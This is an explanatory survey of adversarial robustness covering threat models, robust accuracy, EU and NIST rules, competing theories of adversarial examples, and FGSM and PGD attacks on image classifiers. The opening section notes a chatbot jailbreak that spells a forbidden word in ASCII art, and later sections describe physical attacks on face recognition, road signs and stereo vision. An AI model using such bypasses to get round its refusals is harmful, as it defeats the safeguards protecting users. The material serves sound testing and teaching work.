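# Adversarial robustness of image and language models and its use in making machine learning reliable

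## What adversarial examples are and how a robustness requirement is stated

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when somebody has altered its inputs to make it fail. The altered inputs are called adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes them as inputs with small changes, chosen to do the most harm, that make the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers have found them for spam filters, malware detectors, speech recognisers and chatbots, but they have mostly measured robustness on image classifiers, and the field's vocabulary comes from that work.

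*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) contains the best-known early pictures of adversarial examples. The team took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, labelled correctly, and added to each a faint pattern computed from the network itself. The photographs looked unchanged to a human eye, but AlexNet labelled every altered one shown in the paper "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in which a computer usually stores a colour's brightness.

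Adversarial examples in text look quite different from those in images. A chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word may answer the same request when the user draws the word in ASCII art, a picture built from keyboard characters. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that the two requests mean the same thing, so the chatbot should have treated them alike. Yet the requests have little in common when compared character by character. Much of the trouble with language models arises because a "small change" is hard to define for a sentence, while it is easy to define for an image.

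A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, called classes. Its developers train it on labelled examples by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. The gradient of the loss gives, for each number the loss depends on, how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Developers use the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker leaves the weights unchanged and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to raise it.

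A convolutional network moves stacked layers of small pattern detectors across an image. A transformer splits its input into pieces (patches of an image, or word fragments called tokens) and updates each piece at every layer using information from the others. A language model predicts the next token from the text so far, and the large language models behind today's chatbots are transformers.

### Where the idea came from

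Attacks of this kind are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace them to theoretical work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004, in which spammers misspelled telltale words or added innocent ones. In 2013 two groups independently found a more general method, which was to use the gradient to find the damaging change.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) trained a simple classifier to tell two handwritten digits apart. They then altered a "3", within a limit on the total change in grey level, until the classifier took it for a "7", though it didn't look much like one. Their more serious target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting the keywords in them. Adding as few as 5 to 10 keywords got malicious files past a linear detector, which compares a weighted sum of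 keyword counts with a threshold, almost every time.

The other group, Szegedy and colleagues, named adversarial examples and compared adversarial changes with random noise. On one small network for handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 caused an error on every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same network, and noise of size 0.3, about five times the adversarial change, caused errors on 5% of the images. So a developer who adds random noise to some test images and sees no errors has learned almost nothing about adversarial examples. They are so rare that random sampling misses them, even though they are close enough to the original images for a search to find. Researchers disagree about why trained models have them.

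### Measuring the size of a change

Write x for the original input and x + δ for the altered one. The perturbation δ is a list of numbers, one for every value in the input, and a norm condenses the list into a single size. Three norms are in common use:

- ℓ∞, the largest entry in absolute value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|
- ℓ2, the ordinary Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)
- ℓ1, the sum of the absolute entries: ‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ|

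If an attacker raises one input value by 3, lowers another by 4 and leaves the rest unchanged, the perturbation has ℓ∞ size 4, ℓ2 size 5 and ℓ1 size 7. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use. The altered input must also be valid, so every pixel must stay within the range from black to white.

Most published scores are measured on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as cat, truck and frog. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and 50,000 more used as the test set. Models usually take in each photograph at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

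The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so an attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction. On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255, and the same value can range from 116 to 124. Each change is small, but the attacker can simultaneously change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image or all 150,528 in a 224×224 ImageNet image, moving each in whichever direction does the most damage.

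A robustness score is close to meaningless without its norm, because different norms allow different perturbations. A perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget on that dataset is only 0.5, which rules out most of the perturbations the ℓ∞ budget allows. But an attacker with that ℓ2 budget could spend all of it on a single colour value and move it by 127 steps on the 0–255 scale, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits.

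There are also two ways of using a budget. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the *smallest* change that produces a chosen wrong label:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with x + δ a valid image,

where f is the classifier and l the label. Biggio and colleagues fixed the maximum distance in advance and looked for the change within it that makes the classifier most confidently wrong. Their reason was practical. An input that only just crosses the line between two classes is easy to stop, since the defender can move the threshold a little. Most robustness requirements now take the fixed-budget form, because it turns into a pass or a fail for every image.

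### What a threat model has to settle

A norm and a budget limit only the size of the change an attacker may make. The full robustness requirement is the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change and by how much, what they know and may query, and which errors count.

The changes an attacker is allowed to make depend on the application. In an image, the attacker can usually change every pixel. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, distinguishes dense changes, which affect the whole image, from sparse ones, which affect a few pixels. In a PDF file, adding an object is simple but removing one tends to corrupt the file, so Biggio and colleagues allowed their attacker to raise keyword counts but not lower them. The ℓ1 size of the change was then the number of keywords added. For spam, they suggested limiting the number of words altered, since changing too many would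 destroy the spammer's message.

Knowledge comes in grades. A white-box attacker has the weights and the gradients, and in NIST's usage knows about any defence as well. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. Between them are grey-box attackers, who might know a model's architecture and not its weights. (The labels aren't stable. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, file attacks that query the model under grey-box, and keep "black-box" for an attacker with no access whatever. It pays to check which meaning an author has in mind.)

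Keeping a model secret offers little protection. Biggio and colleagues gave their weaker attacker no access to the detector or its training data, only 100 sample files and the labels the detector assigned to them. The attacker trained a substitute model on those files, attacked the substitute, and evaded the real detector almost as often as an attacker with full knowledge. Szegedy and colleagues also found that some of their altered images fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

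The number of queries an attacker can make matters when the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks of this kind, called black-box attacks, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A provider that limits each account to 100 queries can argue for assuming a weaker attacker, but an attacker with ten accounts could still make 1,000.

Finally, a robustness requirement must specify which errors count. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong answer the attacker has chosen. *Wild Patterns* calls these error-generic and error-specific attacks. They hardly differ mathematically, since the untargeted attacker pushes the output as far as possible from the correct answer and the targeted attacker pulls it as close as possible to the chosen one. Their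 practical meaning can differ a lot. For example, ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, and an untargeted attack succeeds completely if the model confuses two terriers. Most robustness scores use untargeted attacks because they are the harder test for the model.

A usable requirement might be that the model must correctly classify at least 65% of CIFAR-10 test images under every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255. The attacker has the weights and knows the defence, and any wrong class counts as a failure. If any part of this requirement is missing, two honest testers can get very different numbers.

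### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every allowed change. For n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ,

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 𝟙{ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ },

where 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum does the work here. One harmful δ anywhere within the budget sets that image's contribution to zero.

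Suppose a model classifies 940 of 1,000 clean images correctly, for a clean accuracy of 94%. A tester then attacks those 940 images and makes the model misclassify 230 of them. That leaves 710 correct, so robust accuracy is 71%. The 60 images that the model got wrong from the start count as failures because the attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The attack success rate is 230 out of 940, or about 24%. Subtracting that from 100% and reporting "76% robust" would be wrong because it leaves out the 60 original mistakes.

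Nobody can try every δ, so the 71% is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy on these images. It measures accuracy only against the attacks the tester ran. If a better attack makes the model misclassify 50 more of the 1,000 images, the figure drops to 66%, although the model hasn't changed. With 1,000 images, the figure also has a sampling error of nearly three points either way, so a one-point lead over another model is weak evidence of greater robustness.

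### Two reasons for wanting robustness

People want this property for two rather different reasons, and they often write one requirement as though it served both.

Where the concern is security, the threat model ought to describe the person who gains from the model's mistakes. Real attackers seldom care whether their changes stay within a norm bound. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images, which doesn't require gradients. ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US states used to verify benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody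 else. A model with excellent robustness at a perturbation bound of 8/255 might have stopped none of them. A security requirement should therefore start from the resources and access that attackers have, and query limits or human review of doubtful cases can count towards meeting it.

The other concern is reliability, where there may be no attacker and the adversarial search serves as a severe test. If *no* change within the budget can alter the answer, then no accidental change of that size can either, whether it comes from sensor noise or image compression. For this purpose, the tester should assume full knowledge of the model and unlimited queries, because secrecy doesn't make the model more stable. A poor score doesn't mean that the model will often fail in ordinary use, as the noise figures from Szegedy and colleagues show. Even with a good score, the model has been shown to resist only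 small changes. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives a hospital's new X-ray machine as an example of an accidental shift in the data. A new machine can change the look of an entire image by far more than 8/255.

### Attacks that no norm describes

Norm limits are least suitable when the attacker alters the scene in front of the camera rather than the image file. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face-recognition system or impersonate someone else, and black and white stickers on road signs that mislead a sign classifier. The stickers are visible to anyone, but they work because passers-by take them for ordinary vandalism.

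*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a September announcement from the University of Florida, describes an attack on stereo vision, in which two cameras side by side estimate how far away things are. The system matches each point in the left image with the same point in the right one, and regular stripes produce several matches that look equally good. The computer scientist Sara Rampazzi and her team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The weakness appeared across several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and a small, well-placed pattern was enough to exploit it.

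No budget on pixel values captures this attack. The projector changes a few pixels by a large part of their range and leaves the others alone, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would exclude the attack from the requirement without preventing it on the road. A requirement for such a system would have to specify where a pattern may appear, how large it may be, and the distances, angles and lighting under which the estimate must hold. It would also need a different definition of error, because a depth estimator returns distances rather than classes. For instance, an error of more than half a metre might count as a failure.

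Rampazzi also notes that the effect can occur without an attacker, since a striped fence could cause it. This makes it both a safety problem and a security problem, which call for different tests. A safety test would measure how often such patterns occur along real routes, while a security test would look for the worst pattern that somebody could project.

### What NIST and EU law now require

NIST's March 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is the closest thing to an official vocabulary. It defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The definition doesn't specify a norm or limit the size of the modification, and the word "misbehave" extends it to chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to test every new defence against strong adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Their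 guidance is voluntary, and they don't recommend an acceptable level of risk because that depends on the application.

European law is binding but vaguer. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen university applicants or serve as safety components in machinery. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It calls for measures, "where appropriate", against inputs designed to make the model err, and names adversarial examples explicitly. The article doesn't set a norm, a budget or a minimum score. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the paragraph on declarations doesn't mention robust accuracy.

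Nolte and colleagues show that "robustness" in Article 15 of the Act means resistance to unintentional causes, while what machine learning researchers call adversarial robustness falls mostly under "cybersecurity". A robust accuracy of 71% is therefore probably evidence for the cybersecurity requirement rather than the robustness one. The same authors also point out that the Act regulates whole systems while researchers mostly measure models, which seems the more serious mismatch in practice. A model's score doesn't cover the camera that supplies its images or the person who checks its output.

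None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act, leaving the wording of Article 15 unchanged but allowing the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for some regulated products where other EU product law already protects people at least as well. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now has the high-risk rules starting on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The delay is largely due to late technical standards, which are supposed to turn "appropriate" into something a provider can check. The European Commission has acknowledged that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline, and in July 2026 Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) still described the standards as forthcoming. Until the standards are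 published, a provider has to write the threat model without them and be ready to defend it.

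## Why trained models have adversarial examples

An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for three facts. First, nearly all networks have them; *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) says most convolutional networks do. Second, examples built against one model often fool another. Third, adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made against it, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

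Adversarial examples do not seem to come from random quirks of individual networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on handwritten digits from different random starting points and combined their answers, which should cancel out such quirks. An attack on the combined networks still caused errors on 91.1% of the altered digits. Four other explanations have better support, but none is generally accepted.

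### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the input values, wᵀx, where w lists the weights, so a perturbation δ changes the score by wᵀδ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker raises the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative, so δ = ε · sign(w). Each input then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the total change is

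wᵀδ = ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁.

In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, then ‖w‖₁ is 30.72, and changing each value by 8/255, with the same sign as its weight, raises the score by about 0.96. If the signs are chosen at random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the change in score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of (8/255) × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The change with matching signs is 55 times this standard deviation. If it takes a change of 0.5 to flip the decision, the attacker needs about half the 8/255 budget, whereas random signs would have to produce a change of 29 standard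 deviations. This is why random noise did so little harm in the experiments by Szegedy and colleagues.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because such parts are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the attack on linear models to work on deep networks too, with the gradient of the loss in place of w. A single step that changed each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, made one digit-recognition network misclassify 89.4% of its test images. They also tracked the network's output along the attack direction and found wrong answers over long, continuous stretches rather than in isolated pockets.

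That helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. An attacker needs only a roughly right direction, and two networks that learn similar weights from the same task will share many such directions. Goodfellow and colleagues looked at adversarial images that both a deep network and a linear classifier got wrong. The linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A strongly nonlinear model, whose units respond only near particular points, did so 54.3% of the time. Adversarial training also fits this explanation, though more loosely, since a deep network can in principle hold its output steady around each training image, which a linear one can't do.

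*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of input space, so if the explanation held literally, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. They did not, and the networks were significantly more nonlinear along the attack direction than along random ones. The paper concludes that the explanation's basic assumption is false. That seems right for exact linearity, but it doesn't rule out a weaker version, because a nonlinear function can still rise steeply in one direction.

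The linear account shows what an attacker can do with thousands of small weights, but its larger gap is that it doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns no human can see. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), by Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin, attributes adversarial examples to overfitting. They argued that the boundary between two classes tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, until it lies close to the data. If so, the patterns that attackers exploit would be accidents of training that don't help classify new images.

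### Features that predict well and break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued the opposite: many of those patterns are real regularities in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

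- useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0
- robustly useful: E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

where E is the average over the data. A feature that passes only the first test is a "non-robust feature". Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network has no reason to favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well. An attacker can then reverse the texture without touching the ears.

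In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that all look mislabelled to a person. They first trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. They then altered each training image, by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, until that classifier assigned it to a different class, and relabelled it as that class. The resulting dataset contains what look like dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on this dataset and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

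The new network classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly when the wrong classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when each class was replaced by the next one in the list. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the normal data got 95.3%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the accuracy was 87.9% with random wrong classes and 64.4% with shifted ones.

The 43.7% result is more telling because every visible cue in that collection consistently points to the wrong class. A network that learned from those cues would label normal images as the next class, but the new network did this for only 16.2% of test images. It must therefore have learned mostly from the perturbations, and what it learned from them worked on unaltered images. This could not have happened if the perturbations had only exploited accidents of the first network.

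In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images. Changing only the data made the network much more robust, though far less so than adversarial training, which reached 82.5% robust accuracy.

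This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on the same kind of data should pick up the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled collection. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

#### The replies

The journal *Distill* published a set of responses, several with new experiments. The most serious, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), shows that some adversarial examples are accidents of a single network. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fool one network while ten others, trained separately for the same task, still give the right answer. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack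 fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. Training on the perturbed images with shifted labels also taught a network nothing that carried over to normal test images, where it scored 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on the standard attack's images.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features, in which a classifier must tell nearly black images from nearly white ones after training on data with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Overfitting can therefore cause adversarial examples even when the data has no fragile features.

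Another response, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), questions the 63.3% result. When labels are random, an attack can add a trace of a *robust* feature, such as a slight tint, that correlates with the new label. Goh trained a linear model on robust features alone and got 23.5% on normal test images. The same method gave 6.8% for the shifted-label collection, which is below chance, so leaked robust features do not explain the 43.7% result.

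Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) showed that a network can learn from mislabelled images without adversarial perturbations. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy. On his reading, the wrong labels leak information about the first network, and the second network partly copies it. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that copying useful features is what they claim happens. They also made the good point that Nakkiran's images carry the labels the first network gives them, yet no useful features get copied, so agreement with the first network isn't enough for the second to learn them.

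Engstrom and colleagues accepted that accidental adversarial examples exist and denied claiming that the data are the only cause. They still claim that removing accidents from models won't remove adversarial examples. More recent work distinguishes accidental adversarial examples from those caused by the data, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the accidental ones "adversarial bugs".

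Researchers are less sure what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) points out that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and questions whether it can. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and that the network's detectors for them are easy to trigger falsely. If so, adversarial examples arise partly from how the network represents its features.

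### More features than neurons

A layer with n neurons outputs n numbers, which mark a point in n-dimensional space. Researchers who study the internal workings of networks often treat each feature as a direction in that space. Up to n directions can be at right angles to one another. If a network represents more features than that, some directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 numbers.

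Let feature i have direction vᵢ, of length 1, and strength aᵢ. Reading off feature j then gives

vⱼᵀh = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢᵀvⱼ), summed over all i other than j,

where h is the layer's output. The sum is interference from other features. On normal images few features are active at once, so it stays small, and the network can learn a threshold that ignores it. An attacker can activate many overlapping features slightly and at the same time. If 50 features each overlap the target by 0.1 and the attacker raises each one by 0.1, the target reads 0.5 too high.

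Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, ran three experiments on this idea. The first used toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then try to reconstruct them. Such networks use more superposition when each feature is active less often, so Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by training 30 networks on data of different sparsity. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. This is imperfect causal evidence, because changing the sparsity also changes the data being attacked, though Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have weakened the trend.

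Their second experiment showed the reverse causal effect, that robustness training reduces superposition. Toy networks trained adversarially at the same levels of sparsity stored fewer features per neuron. In the pair of networks they compared closely, features overlapped about half as much in the robust one.

The third experiment used ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different strengths of adversarial training. Nobody can count the features in a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of features. The reconstructions were better for the more robust networks, which they took as a sign of less superposition. But reconstruction quality is only a proxy, because an output that varied in fewer directions might also be easier to rebuild, even with the same amount of superposition.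 The experiment also changed robustness rather than superposition, which Gorton and Lewis had no way to change in a real network. The evidence that superposition reduces robustness, the causal direction that matters most for explaining adversarial examples, therefore comes only from toy models.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the most damaging perturbation for a toy classifier from the overlaps between its class directions. The attacks that a standard gradient method found matched it closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier is linear and its best attack follows the gradient whether or not any features overlap. More interestingly, the share of attacks that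 transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

### Regions that nearly fill image space

According to an older geometric argument, adversarial examples arise because the data have so many dimensions. Points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions typically lie about 0.02 from any given plane through the centre. Such a plane therefore passes close to almost every point, and no other way of halving the sphere leaves the points farther from the boundary. For data like these, no classifier could be robust. Ilyas and colleagues object that this can't be the full explanation for photographs, because people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on the standard image datasets.

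*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that real image classes are far more tightly clustered than the impossibility proofs assume, but that smaller changes are still enough to fool a network as resolution rises. On one collection of images, the average squared change per pixel fell about fifteenfold between the lowest resolution tested, 64, and the highest, 400. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry, the structure of real images or the networks.

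Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a March preprint, shift attention from the dimension of image space to that of the regions a network carves out of it. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to c with high confidence:

PM = { x in [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

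where D is the number of input values. To sample it, they start from pure noise and follow the gradient until the network is more than 90% confident that it sees, say, a cat. For an ordinary network the result still looks like noise to a person.

They measure dimension in two ways. The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions. It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line and D if the variation is equal in all D directions. The second method estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound when the dimension is large. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images. The nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the network and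 about 20 for natural images. The often-quoted contrast between 3,060 and 20 mixes the two measures.

If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any image should be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues make this precise with a toy region, a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in D-dimensional image space. The expected squared distance from a random image is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max{ 0, √(d/6) − R }²,

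where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. Each dimension in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, nearly the same as between two random images. In their simulation it fell to about 50 for an ellipsoid with the full 3,072 dimensions. That is still a length of about 7, however, four times the longest perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. The toy model gets the trend right without producing adversarial examples of realistic size.

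Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had manifolds that were lower in dimension and further from random images. Even the most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, roughly 25 times the ratio for natural images. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the horse, dog and deer manifolds had ratios between 80 and 140, and samples from them were recognisable as those animals.

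These correlations don't establish that excess dimension causes vulnerability. Adversarial training could reduce both, and the study didn't lower the dimension by any other means to see whether robustness improved. The measurements of dimension and distance also aren't independent, because both come from searches that start from noise. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the sample is still almost pure noise, so it counts as both close and high-dimensional. The 90% confidence threshold is also harder to reach for robust networks, which are typically only 60–70% confident on images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. This may account for some of the difference in dimension.

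### Which predictions separate the accounts

The four accounts are largely compatible because they describe different stages of the same process. Training data contain fragile but predictive patterns, a network may store them in overlapping directions, its responses to many small changes add up, and the regions it assigns to each class spread through most of image space. Gorton and Lewis, for example, reinterpret the mislabelled-image experiment, suggesting that the perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features. Salvatore and colleagues, however, argue that reliance on fragile features wouldn't by itself explain why robust networks compress their whole manifold.

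There is already some evidence on the points where the accounts disagree. If linearity were the main cause, less linear networks should be harder to fool, but Ilyas and colleagues report that they aren't. The fragile-features account predicts that a new network can learn something only from perturbations that transfer. Nakkiran's images fit that prediction, although he made them to criticise the account.

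Testing whether attacks transfer between networks could also help distinguish fragile features from superposition as the cause of adversarial examples. If fragile features are enough to explain them, attacks should transfer between any two networks that use the same features. If the arrangement of features matters, two networks could use the same features and still not be vulnerable to the same attacks, which is what Stevinson and colleagues found in their toy networks. Another test is to give a network more neurons while holding its set of features fixed. This should make the network more robust if overlap between features is the cause, and should change little if the fragility comes from the data. Holding the features fixed is difficult, since a wider network may learn more of them.

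Compressing a network's perceptual manifolds without training it on adversarial examples would settle whether their excess dimension causes adversarial vulnerability. If the network's robust accuracy under strong attack rose, developers could improve robustness by reducing dimension directly. If it stayed near zero, low dimension would be only a by-product of adversarial training.

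## Attacking an image model to test it

A tester runs a sequence of attacks on a model, starting with the one that needs the least compute. For example, if the requirement is 65% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 and a one-step attack already takes the model below 65%, the tester can stop, because later attacks can only lower the figure. Otherwise, the tester runs a stronger attack.

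### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues based on their linear account of adversarial examples. With L for the loss, the altered image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

On a linear model, this step does the most harm the budget allows. For one linear model that classifies handwritten digits as 3s or 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

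In a deep network, the gradient gives the slope only at the original image, and the slope may be quite different a short distance away. Passing FGSM is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, but *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) treats failing it as ruling out any meaningful claim to robustness.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. With step size η, the update is

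x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) ),

where P, the projection, pulls the result back inside the budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it clips each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range from 0 to 1. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself rather than its sign, and the projection multiplies a perturbation that is too long by ε/‖δ‖₂.

A model with a two-pixel input is small enough to work through by hand. Let its score be 2x₁ − x₂, where a positive score means the correct class. The input is (0.5, 0.4), the budget is 0.25 and the step size is 0.1. The weights are (2, −1), so the attacker lowers the score by reducing the first pixel and raising the second.

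| Step | Pixels before clipping | Pixels after clipping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.0 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.25, 0.65) | −0.15 |

After two steps the input lies exactly on the boundary between the classes. The third step would bring the total change to each pixel to 0.3, so the projection cuts it to 0.25, and the model now misclassifies the input. A fourth step would end at the same point. FGSM reaches that point in a single step because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere. PGD's extra computation is only worthwhile on models whose gradient changes as the input changes.

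On such models the result also depends on where the search begins, because the search can get stuck at a point where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but the prediction is still correct. Testers therefore run PGD from several random starting points inside the budget, a method called random restarts. The attack succeeds on an image if any of these runs does.

An attack from a random start also needs enough steps to cross the allowed region. If the two-pixel search starts at (0.75, 0.15), the worst corner for the attacker, the score starts at 1.35 and is still 0.45 after three steps. A tester who stopped there would record the model as robust on this input, but two more steps bring the score to −0.15. The number of steps times the step size should therefore be at least 2ε, the full width of the region. *CARD* (2026), a paper on training small robust networks, uses typical settings. Its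 20 steps of 2/255 cover 40/255, which is more than the region's width of 16/255 at a budget of 8/255.

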